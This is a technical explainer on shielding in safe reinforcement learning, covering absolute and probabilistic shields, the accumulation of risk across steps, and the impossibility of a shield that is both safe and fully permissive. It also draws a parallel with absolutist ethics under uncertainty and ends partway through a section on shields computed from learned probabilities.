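# Combining formal safety constraints with learned estimates in AI decision-support systems

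## Constraint layers and learned estimates

Many systems that recommend or make consequential decisions combine a model trained on data with a *constraint layer*. The model supplies a *learned estimate*, a number for the probability or severity of an outcome. The constraint layer checks proposed actions against explicit rules and can block or replace them. For example, a prediction model may recommend any dose for a patient, but an infusion pump with a dose cap delivers no more than the cap.

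Engineers can sometimes prove that a rule will hold, given a description of the environment it operates in. For a trained model, they can use its record on past cases to estimate how often it errs, but they can rarely tell whether it will be right on the next case. The proof applies to the combined system only if no learned estimate can override the rule. How the parts are combined therefore matters as much as the quality of either one.

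*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a drone that carries a package across a grid of cells, some of which hold buildings. Wind from the southwest can push the drone off course. A learning program proposes moves, and a constraint layer permits or blocks them. No person takes part during the flight, so these two programs and the engineers who wrote the constraint layer's rule beforehand determine which moves the drone attempts.

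### States, actions and rules

A *state* is everything the model records about the situation at one moment, here the cell the drone occupies. An *action* is one of the options available in that state, here north, east, south or west. A *policy* assigns each state either one action or a probability for each available action.

Because of the wind, the same action can lead to different states. The standard way to describe this is a *Markov decision process*, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In cell 4A of the drone's grid, the action north leads to cell 4B with probability $p$ and to cell 5B, one column further east, with probability $1-p$. A constraint layer checks actions against a description of this kind, called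 a *world model*.

The learning program in the example uses reinforcement learning to find a policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that have brought more reward. Many such programs learn a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Ranking the actions by Q-value gives the program's proposal.

A *safety specification* is a rule whose every violation is complete after finitely many steps and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that involves timing, "an open valve stays open for at least three seconds". "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety specification, because no finite stretch of flight proves that the drone will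 never arrive. Standard constructions add to each state the history that the timing rules depend on, such as how long the valve has been open, so that any safety specification can be expressed as a set of unsafe states that the system must never enter.

### Computing an absolute shield

A *shield* is a constraint layer that an algorithm computes from a safety specification and a world model. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning from earlier work on programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. The strictest version, the absolute shield, allows no risk.

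The computation first discards the probabilities. In the Markov decision process, a gust blows with probability $1-p$. The new model replaces this chance with a second player, the environment, which can choose a gust whenever one is possible. The drone moves, the environment responds, and the two choices together determine the next cell. Treating the wind as an adversary makes the result hold for every wind that the model allows.

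The algorithm then works backwards from the disasters:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every further state in which, for each action of the agent, the environment has a reply that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing.
4. In each unmarked state, permit exactly those actions for which every reply leads to an unmarked state.

In symbols, let $U$ be the set of unsafe states and $\delta(s,a,e)$ the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the environment replies with $e$. The marked sets grow as

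$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } \delta(s,a,e) \in D_k \,\}.$$

When the growth stops, the states outside the marked set form the *winning region* $W$, and the permitted actions in a state $s$ are

$$P(s) = \{\, a : \delta(s,a,e) \in W \text{ for every } e \,\}.$$

The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph of states and moves.

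On the drone's grid, cells 5A and 5B hold buildings, so step 1 marks them. The moves that matter next are these:

| Cell and move | Where the drone can end up | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 4A, north | 4B, or 5B with a gust | a gust causes a collision |
| 4A, east | 5A, or 5B with a gust | a collision either way |
| 3A, north | 3B, or 4B with a gust | depends on 3B and 4B |
| 3A, east | 4A, or 4B with a gust | 4A is already marked |

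Koenighofer and colleagues mark 4A in the first pass because the environment can follow either north or east with a move into 5B. Moving east from 3A can then end in a marked cell even without a gust, so the shield blocks it. The shield allows north from 3A only if 3B and 4B are both still unmarked after the last pass. The second pass adds the cells from which the environment can force a collision in two steps, and the third adds those from which it needs three.

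The value of $p$ does not affect which moves are blocked. A gust with a one-in-a-million chance of blowing blocks the same moves as a gust that blows half the time. According to the survey, this can make the method overly conservative.

A shield mostly intervenes before anything has gone wrong. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a state critical when some of its actions are acceptable and others are not. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle kept its speed, it would reach position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps. The shield therefore permits only braking at position 3, while the obstacle is still four positions away. If the obstacle were more than five metres away, the shield would also let the vehicle keep its speed.

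Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between one and two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and bring a tank at 94 to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that holds 3. Both limits are derived from the specification and the world model rather than set by hand, and they are correct only as long as the stated flow rates are.

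### Checking before or after the choice

In *pre-shielding*, the shield acts first. It hands the learning program the list $P(s)$, and the program picks from the list. In *post-shielding*, the program picks first and the shield inspects the result. A permitted action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the shield executes a *fallback*, a replacement that a function $f$ selects from the permitted actions:

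$$\sigma_{\text{post}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in P(s), \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes several choices for $f$. It can be a fixed action known to be safe, such as braking, or the permitted action with either the lowest risk or the highest Q-value. Choosing the highest Q-value disturbs the learned policy least.

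The choice between the two designs often depends on convenience. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that will not be retrained. During training, though, it can interfere with learning because the reward comes from the action the shield executes, which may differ from the one the program proposed. Koenighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the program submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

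Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of updating the policy after the shield replaces an action. The first punishes the blocked action, and the second gives it the reward that the replacement earned. With either method, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions and may be far from safe on its own, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In both designs the learned part only chooses among permitted actions. The set $P(s)$ comes from the specification and the world model, and the algorithm fixes it before the drone takes off. Q-values rank the actions in $P(s)$ but cannot add new ones.

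### The two classical guarantees

An absolute shield provides two guarantees, which Alshiekh and colleagues call correctness and minimum interference. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate them as properties of whole policies. Strong safety means that the shield turns every policy into one that never reaches an unsafe state. Strong permissiveness means that the shield leaves every policy that was already safe unchanged. More generally, *permissiveness* is the extent to which a constraint layer leaves safe actions and policies unchanged.

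If the drone starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there, whatever the environment does. Every state in the region has at least one permitted action, since the algorithm would otherwise have marked that state. No state in the region is unsafe, so the drone never reaches an unsafe one.

The shield is permissive in the sense that it never blocks an action of a policy that has no chance of ever causing a collision. If the shield blocked such an action, some possible reply from the environment would lead into the marked set, where the environment can force a collision whatever the policy does next. The policy would then have some chance of causing a collision, which contradicts the assumption.

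Both arguments require the tolerated risk to be exactly zero. In that case, any possible route to a collision rules out an action, so the shield can judge each action from the current state alone, without knowing what the policy would have done if the wind had been different. If the rule tolerates some risk, say one collision in ten flights, whether a risky action is acceptable may depend on the risks the policy takes elsewhere. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between zero and one, there are models on which no shield has both guarantees.

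Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible among all shields that are safe in *every* environment consistent with the world model. For any blocked action, their proof constructs an environment, compatible with everything observed so far, in which that action would carry a real chance of violation. The actual environment may be milder, so a vague world model can make the shield more restrictive than necessary, even when safety is unaffected. In the water tank, the shield at one point forbids closing the valve because the level might fall too far, although the level might equally have stayed where it was.

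### What the guarantee is relative to

Four conditions stand behind the proof, and it gives no protection where one of them fails.

The world model has to include everything that can happen. In the lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) describes the availability of an accurate world model as the method's central assumption. If the water tank's inlet can deliver three litres a second, more than the model allows, opening the valve at 93 can add nine litres and overflow the tank, even though the shield works as designed. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model, so the underlying game counts as won once the environment does something the model rules out.

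An absolute shield needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proves this. It also proves that, for rules that only require the agent to avoid bad states, a model that lists too many transitions still yields a valid shield. Engineers can therefore include transitions they are unsure about, although this makes the shield more restrictive. Omitting a possible transition is the dangerous error, and it can happen when engineers simplify the model, as they usually must. The drone's model can safely leave out the air temperature and the delivery address, which makes it much smaller, but leaving out a feature that affects collisions invalidates the result. The survey reports shields for models with billions of states and adds that real applications may require far more.

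A shield also depends on correct identification of the current state. Pranger and Könighofer require the user to write a translation function that maps each raw observation to a state of the model, rounding continuous readings where the model is coarser. If a drone is in 4A but its position sensor reports 3A, it receives the permitted moves for 3A. These may include north, which can cause a collision from 4A if there is a gust. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a vision system, where a shield can keep the drone out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot make the camera recognise an obstacle. If the observation comes from a trained model, the guarantee depends on a learned component, and statistical bounds on that component's errors hold only under further conditions.

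The wording of the rule also limits what it covers. "Do not crash into a building" covers cells 5A and 5B but not other aircraft. It doesn't require the drone to reach its destination, so a drone that circles forever over an empty field satisfies it. Engineers can partly compensate by adding safety rules, such as one that blocks states in which the battery is too low to reach the destination. This keeps arrival possible, but ensures it only under an assumption about the learning program, such as that it will eventually try every permitted action.

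Finally, a safe action has to exist. If the marking process reaches the drone's starting cell, the environment can force a collision from the outset, and no absolute shield is available. Koenighofer and colleagues see lowering the safety requirement as the practical solution. Poor information can also leave a shield without a safe action. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports experiments in which several agents move on one grid. Dense obstacles and a narrow field of observation sometimes left the shield with no safe joint move to propose, but such failures quickly became rare as the agents observed more. When no action is permitted, the system's fallback determines what it does, and a learned estimate can have an influence there that it has nowhere else in this design.

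### Penalties and cost limits

Shielding is one of three common approaches to safety in reinforcement learning. The other two are easy to confuse with it because they also involve something that looks like a rule.

The first alternative is a penalty. Engineers subtract points from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe, so that it learns to avoid it. But gains elsewhere in the reward can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for a collision and 0.01 for each step of flight. A shortcut that saves five steps but has a 3% chance of a collision gains 0.05 and loses 0.03 on average, so the best policy takes the shortcut. With a larger penalty, it takes a larger gain to justify the same risk, but a large enough gain still does. The agent also has to incur the penalty before it can learn from it, which in practice means collisions during training. In one of the survey's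 grid worlds, where random wind can blow the drone into a building, the agent trained on rewards and penalties alone settled on the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of a crash.

With a limit on average harm, the algorithm maximises reward while trying to keep the expected total of a separate quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a ceiling. This removes the direct trade between reward and harm. However, the ceiling applies to an average over many runs, so it does not rule out any particular collision, and during training the algorithm can estimate that average only from its own experience. Unlike a reward penalty or an average limit, a shield acts on each action at the moment of execution, and it works from the first step of training, when the learned estimates are worthless.

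*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares a shield with a penalty in an adversarial demonstration, set in a grid world with two drones. The learning agent controls one drone and has to deliver packages without hitting the buildings or the other drone. The shield's computation treats the second drone as an opponent that actively tries to collide, so the guarantee holds however it really moves. Both versions of the agent receive a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for each safety violation and a small deduction for each step, but only one has a pre-shield. Both use the same standard algorithm, which accepts a list of forbidden actions, with its default settings.

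Koenighofer and colleagues averaged results over five runs of about 100,000 steps. The shielded agent committed no violations. The unshielded agent committed many before it learned to avoid the other drone (the chart's scale runs to 1,500). Both agents ended with similar rewards, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone.

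The proof already implied the zero in this result because the shield and the simulation describe the same grid. For the same reason, the experiment could not have revealed a faulty world model or a misread position. The authors did need the experiment to find out that the shield sped up learning here. They warn that a shield can also hinder learning, since an agent that never experiences unsafe states may generalise less well, and a very restrictive shield can keep it from finding the best policy. Five runs in one small grid world cannot show which effect dominates elsewhere. Most early applications of shielding were in computer games, and applications in robotics and autonomous driving have followed only recently.

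## Risk thresholds as constraints

An absolute shield exists only if the agent can avoid every unsafe state whatever the environment does, and in many environments this cannot be guaranteed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone, which cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft move irregularly enough. Sensors and actuators pose the same problem because their failures are rare but can be catastrophic. Leaving sensor failures out of the model is too optimistic, but assuming that every sensor always fails is too pessimistic to yield a useful shield. The survey's compromise is to assign each failure a probability and keep the overall probability of disaster low.

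A *risk threshold* $\nu$ changes the rule "never reach an unsafe state" to "reach an unsafe state with probability at most $\nu$". A shield that uses such a threshold is called a *probabilistic shield*. Setting $\nu = 0$ restores the original rule, but with any larger value, a run can reach an unsafe state even though every step looked acceptable.

### Calculating the lowest attainable risk

The shield evaluates an action by calculating the probability of disaster if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The calculation usually covers a limited number of steps, called the horizon. Without this limit, an event with a tiny but constant probability at each step would be certain to happen eventually, and the probabilistic shield would be almost as restrictive as the absolute one. Engineers can set the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life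 or the duration of a safety procedure.

Let $x_n(s)$ be the lowest attainable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe. For any other state, $x_0(s) = 0$, because no steps remain in which anything could go wrong, and for $n \geq 1$

$$x_n(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{n-1}(s').$$

The sum gives the risk of action $a$ by weighting the lowest risk from each possible next state $s'$ by the probability of landing there. The minimum selects the least risky action. The algorithm starts at $n=0$ and works up to the full horizon. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The shield permits every action whose risk is at most $\nu$.

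In the drone's grid, suppose that a gust blows with probability 5%, that only north and east are available, and that the drone can fly on from cells 3B and 4B without risk. North from 4A then has a risk of $0.95 \cdot 0 + 0.05 \cdot 1 = 0.05$, and east from 4A ends in a building either way. The lowest risk in 4A is therefore 0.05, which enters the calculation for 3A:

| Cell and move | Risk | $\nu = 0$ | $\nu = 0.03$ | $\nu = 0.05$ |
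|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4A, north | 0.05 | blocked | blocked | permitted |
| 4A, east | 1 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| 3A, north | 0 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 3A, east | $0.95 \cdot 0.05 = 0.0475$ | blocked | blocked | permitted |

Unlike the absolute shield, this one depends on correct probabilities, which are difficult to estimate from data. If the drone reaches a state where no action meets the threshold, such as 4A with $\nu = 0.03$, the fallback takes over.

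The survey's second demonstration, the grid world with random wind, used these shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5%. In each cell the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. The zero-risk shield sent the drone around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. With the 3% and 5% shields, the drone flew between the buildings and kept only slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent. Agents with these two shields also learned faster and earned more reward than agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

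### A limit on each step does not limit the run

The survey explains the main difficulty with a thought experiment. An agent repeatedly chooses between action A and a riskier action B. The probability of reaching the bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and any policy that takes B at most once obeys this rule. The agent has made its first move and now proposes B. A designer has three options:

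1. Permit B, because the agent can still obey the rule by taking A from then on.
2. Permit B only if the agent did not already take it on the first move.
3. Never permit B.

Never permitting B works in this example, but in other models the same strictness would block every action in some states, even where safe policies exist. Permitting B only once requires a record of past risks. The survey objects that this blocks actions because of risks the agent has already survived, and that such schemes tend to be conservative and hard to compute. It chooses the first option, which the shield described above uses. This shield permits B at every step, so, as the survey acknowledges, an agent that always takes B breaks the rule.

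This happens because the shield starts a new calculation at every step. Once the agent has survived B, it is in a state from which the lowest attainable risk is small again, and the risk it has just taken no longer appears in the sum. Suppose that B leads to disaster with probability 10% each time. If an agent takes B 25 times, the probability of disaster is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93,$$

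although no single action exceeded 10%. To keep the total at 10% with an equal limit on each of the 25 steps, the limit would have to be about 0.42%. That limit would block an agent that wanted to take B only once, whose total risk would be acceptable.

A common variant compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest attainable probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ the same probability if the agent first takes action $a$. A *δ-shield* permits $a$ if

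$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \leq V_{\min}(s).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may carry up to twice the lowest attainable risk. The test does not use the threshold $\nu$, and Heck and colleagues prove that the shield can permit too much risk or block actions unnecessarily. If the safest action has a risk of 10% and another has 14%, the shield permits the second, so one action can exceed a 10% threshold. If the safest action has no risk, the limit is also zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk, even in a model where no policy could exceed the threshold. An additive version limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. It can permit some risk when the safest action has none, but risks can still accumulate from step to step.

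### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield with a complete record of the past cannot always avoid both failures. When the threshold lies strictly between zero and one, there are models on which no shield has both classical guarantees, strong safety and strong permissiveness.

The proof uses a problem with a single chance event and a threshold of one half. A fair coin sends the agent to a left room or a right room. Each room offers one harmless action and one action that leads to the bad state for certain. A policy fixes what the agent would do in each room:

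| Left room | Right room | Probability of the bad state | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| harmful | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | harmful | 0.5 | yes |
| harmful | harmful | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield has both guarantees and an agent in the left room proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks the action, it also interferes with the safe policy in the second row, which violates permissiveness. If the shield lets the action through, it must block the harmful action in the right room, because otherwise the policy in the last row would reach the bad state with certainty. But then it interferes with the policy in the third row, which is also safe.

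The argument works because the shield receives only what has happened and what the agent proposes now. In the left room, the shield cannot distinguish the policies in the second and fourth rows, because they differ only in what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Even a full record of the run does not contain this.

For other thresholds, Heck and colleagues put a random step in front of the same problem. With a threshold of 10%, for example, this step could lead directly to the bad state with probability 5%, to the coin-toss part with probability 10%, and to safety otherwise. The total risk is then at most 10% exactly when the risk in the coin-toss part is at most one half, so the same proof applies.

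### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The shield has no information about the branches that did not occur, so its designer has to make an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues define one shield for the most favourable assumption and another for the least favourable.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every other branch. It keeps a tally of *incurred risk*, the amount by which the agent's choices so far have raised the lowest attainable risk. Let $s_0, \dots, s_t$ be the states visited, $d_{k+1}$ the agent's choice in $s_k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ the probability, given the choices made, that the run follows its actual course up to step $k$. A choice may be random, in which case $Q_{\min}$ averages over its actions. Then

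$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr).$$

The shield permits a choice as long as this sum is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, the margin between the threshold and the lowest risk attainable at the start. Otherwise, it permits only the safest actions.

The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. With $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ for the corresponding highest probabilities, it tallies *incurred safety*:

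$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_{k+1})\bigr).$$

It permits a choice that is not among the safest only if this sum is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$. Until the sum reaches that value, the whole run would not stay within the threshold under the worst assumption about the rest of the run.

Heck and colleagues illustrate both tests with a problem that has two decisions and a risk threshold of 0.2. At each decision, the agent can take a safe action, which moves it on without risk, or a risky one, which leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves it on. A final step then leads to the bad state with probability 0.1, whatever the agent chose earlier. The lowest attainable risk is 0.1 both at the start and after the first decision, while the highest falls from 0.271 to 0.19.

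The agent proposes to toss a fair coin between the risky and the safe action at its first decision. The optimistic shield calculates

$$0.5 \cdot (0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1) + 0.5 \cdot 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.045.$$

The margin is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so it permits the choice. The pessimistic shield calculates

$$0.271 - \bigl(0.5 \cdot (0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.19) + 0.5 \cdot 0.19\bigr) = 0.0405.$$

It requires $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$, so it blocks the same choice. Each verdict is right under its own assumption about the second decision. The total risk is an acceptable 0.145 if the agent takes the safe action there, but 0.2305, which is too high, if it takes the risky one.

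The optimistic shield lets the total risk exceed the threshold. To continue the example, suppose the agent takes the risky action at the second decision however its coin landed. After a risky first action, which the agent takes and survives with probability 0.45, this adds $0.45 \cdot 0.09 = 0.0405$, for a tally of 0.0855. After a safe first action, it adds $0.5 \cdot 0.09 = 0.045$, for a tally of 0.09. Both tallies are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes and the policy's total risk remains 0.2305. The excess appears only when one adds the branches together, because each tally covers only its own branch.

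The pessimistic shield avoids this by replacing the coin toss with the safe action, which gives an incurred safety of $0.271 - 0.19 = 0.081$. That exceeds the required 0.071, so the agent may take any action at the second decision, and the total risk is at most 0.19.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee safety. It guarantees only that the choices along any one path could have come from a safe policy. The pessimistic shield guarantees safety and interferes only when the choices so far could have come from an unsafe policy. In the two-room problem, the optimistic shield permits the harmful action in both rooms, for a total risk of 1, while the pessimistic shield blocks it in both.

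### Saturated shields

In the two-room problem, it would be safe to permit the harmful action in one of the rooms. A shield that does so is *saturated*, meaning that it is safe but would become unsafe if it let any further policy through unchanged. One saturated shield permits the harmful action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. Intermediate saturated shields let the agent take the harmful action with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right. The highest total risk is $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$ for every $p$.

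Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every Markov decision process and every threshold that some policy can meet. None of these shields is more permissive than all the others, so the threshold alone does not determine which actions the agent may take. Someone has to choose the situations in which the agent may use up the tolerated risk, or leave that choice to chance.

The existence proof does not provide a general method for computing such a shield, but the paper gives a procedure that approaches one. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of situations and the choices an agent made in them. For each entry, it calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also permitted that choice, and adds the choice only if this risk is within the threshold. The shield is safe at every stage, but the order of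 the log affects the result because useless choices that come early can use up the allowed risk that useful ones need later. An online version learns from each run but updates the shield only before the next, because changes during a run can let unsafe policies through.

### What the shields did in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated problems. One was a slippery corridor with a pit, on a five-by-three grid. Two were drone deliveries on larger grids, with fixed obstacles and a zone where the drone could hit other drones. The fourth was a power-management problem, where a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out. The smallest model had 15 states and the largest about 87,000.

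The experiments tested three agents in each problem: a greedy one that pursued reward and disregarded safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that chose at random. The thresholds were 5%, 10% and 20% in the corridor, and 1%, 5% and 20% in the other problems. For each combination, the experiments measured the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

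The sharpest contrast came from the greedy agent in the power-management problem with a threshold of 1%:

| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Share of choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.9% | all |
| additive δ-shield | 47.9% | practically all |
| absolute | 0% | 77.1% |
| pessimistic | 0% | 76.7% |
| constructed from a log | 1.0% | 79.2% |
| constructed online | 1.0% | 79.0% |

The δ-shield checked each step and objected to almost none of them, yet the agent reached a bad state in nearly half of all runs. The optimistic shield also broke the limit, with a simulated risk of 16.5%. Both constructed shields kept to it. (The pessimistic, optimistic and online results come from simulated runs of 50 steps and are subject to sampling error, while the authors computed the others from the model.)

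At a risk threshold of 1%, the constructed shields permitted only about two percentage points more of the greedy agent's choices than the absolute shield. The advantage grows with the threshold. At 20%, the shield built from a log permitted 90.8% of choices in the same problem. In the smaller drone problem, it permitted 65.6%, compared with 20.7% for the absolute shield, and held the risk at exactly 20%. The additive δ-shield was hard to tune in the drone problem. It was almost as strict as the absolute shield at 1% and 5%, but at 20% it blocked almost nothing and left the agent's risk at 24%.

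The constructed shields depend on histories repeating. With the random agent in the smaller drone problem, the shield built from a log permitted no more than the absolute shield, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a history, so few log entries apply to later runs. A version that considers only the current state permitted more in that case, 81.2% against 72.2% at the highest threshold, but considerably less in many others.

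A proof establishes that the constructed shields are safe, so the experiments mainly measure permissiveness and computational overhead. The overhead was modest. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 queries per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. However, all four problems have a policy with zero risk, so they don't cover the situation that motivates probabilistic shields, in which some risk is unavoidable. The experiments also use the same model to build the shields and to calculate risks, so the results don't show how the shields behave when the model's probabilities are wrong.

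### The same problem in ethics

Moral philosophers encountered a closely related problem in applying absolute prohibitions under uncertainty. An absolutist theory holds that some kinds of act, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are always wrong, however much good they would do. But people often cannot be sure whether an act is of a forbidden kind. Almost nothing is permissible if any chance of wrongdoing rules out an act, and the prohibition hardly ever applies if only certainty does. The natural compromise is to forbid an act when the probability that it breaks the prohibition exceeds some threshold $t$.

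Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised an objection to this compromise that resembles the accumulation of risk in shields. In their example, as retold in Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Under his moral theory, he must shoot a skier who is trying to kill the people below but must never shoot one who is unaware of the danger. Each skier is innocent with a probability just below the threshold, independently of the other.

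Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent. The marksman ought to shoot the first skier, and he ought to shoot the second. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is $1 - 0.91^2 \approx 17\%$, so he ought not to shoot both. This contradicts the principle that someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the objection to all theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others. He argues that such theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding, or paradoxical in this way. His essay *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* adds that the verdict may depend on whether one counts the two acts as one, which he thinks cannot affect whether they are permissible.

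Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that the combined probability does not matter, because moral constraints protect individual persons and not sums of persons. On their view, each skier has a claim not to be shot if he is too likely to be innocent, but neither has a claim about the probability that at least one of them is innocent, so the marksman may shoot both.

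Tarsney reaches the same verdict by focusing on the agent. On his view, a threshold applies to each choice separately, and the moral status of a combination of choices depends only on the status of each choice in it. He admits that this has an awkward consequence. If the marksman can shoot the skiers separately, he is also permitted to kill both with a single bullet, because he is still making two choices. If he can only shoot them both with a single bullet, he faces one choice with a 17% risk and is not permitted to fire, even though the same people would die with the same probabilities.

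Tarsney also considers where an absolutist could limit the accumulation of risk. He imagines a person who, a thousand times in her life, runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. The probability that she kills at least one is about 99.996%. An absolutist could forbid her to continue once her total risk is too high, but could then permit another person to take the same risk because he had used less of his "moral risk budget". Tarsney finds this implausible.

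Another objection is that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Tarsney answers it by deriving one from the principle that one should never choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose that someone has tickets for a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He ranks keeping a promise highest and breaking one lowest, and he prefers the game to painting if there was no promise. The principle then rules out going to the game exactly when the probability of a promise is at least one half. Tarsney concedes that one half is far too lax for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person, and he leaves room for stricter principles.

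Seth Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* abandons thresholds in the ethics of killing and instead uses a general theory of decisions under uncertainty. If such a theory assigns each violation a finite weight and multiplies that weight by the violation's probability, risks add up without contradiction. But a large enough gain can then outweigh the prohibition, as it can with reward penalties in reinforcement learning. Tarsney objects to this kind of weighing because it removes most of what distinguished a constraint from other reasons.

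Shields that check each step separately are a close parallel. Such a shield permits an action whenever that action's own risk is acceptable, as Tarsney does, with the same result: a series of permitted acts that almost certainly ends in harm. Engineers can more easily accept the remedy he rejects, a risk budget that deducts the risks already taken from the allowance. He objects that a budget treats two people differently because of their pasts, but a drone's operator can use one without wronging the drone.

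The impossibility theorem holds for a different reason. The coin in the proof sends the agent to only one room, so the agent can take only one of the two harmful actions, and the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the other room. If the agent disclosed its whole policy in advance, anyone could calculate the total risk and accept or reject it. Disclosure would not resolve the marksman's conflict, because he already has all of that information.

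The skiers case also differs from the drone case in what happens if nobody acts, because twenty people die if the marksman holds his fire. A shield's specification covers one kind of bad outcome, and replacing a blocked action with the safest one never makes that outcome more likely. A threshold on the probability of wrongful killing leaves out the twenty deaths, just as a threshold on collisions leaves out what happens to a patient whose medicine the drone fails to deliver.

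Shield designers avoid the question of how to count acts by deciding in advance that the threshold applies to a whole run, but they still have to choose what counts as a run. If an operator limits the risk of a collision to 1% per flight and sends out a thousand independent flights at that limit, the chance of at least one collision is 99.996%, the same as for Tarsney's thousand risky acts. To limit the risk across the fleet, the operator has to write the specification for the fleet rather than for each flight.

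## Constraints computed from learned probabilities

The probabilistic shields described so far use exact transition probabilities, which engineers seldom have. Engineers can count how often a gust displaced the drone on earlier flights and use that frequency in the world model. The shield then depends on a learned estimate, and an error in the estimate can make the shield permit the wrong actions.

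### A single estimate or an interval

Suppose the drone has moved north from cell 4A 100 times and met a gust twice. The obvious *point estimate* of the gust probability is the observed share, 2%. With a risk threshold of 3%, a shield that uses this estimate permits the move. But if the true probability is 5%, about 26% of data sets of 100 moves would still contain three gusts or fewer. In those cases, the shield would permit a move that it should block, and nothing in its calculation would reveal the mistake.

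An interval keeps this uncertainty in the calculation. For 2 gusts in 100 moves, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to derive intervals from counts, gives a range from 0.2% to 7.0% with 95% confidence. This means that if engineers collected such data many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true probability. A shield that uses the upper bound of 7.0% blocks the move. With 200 gusts in 10,000 moves, the interval would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%, and the shield could permit the move.

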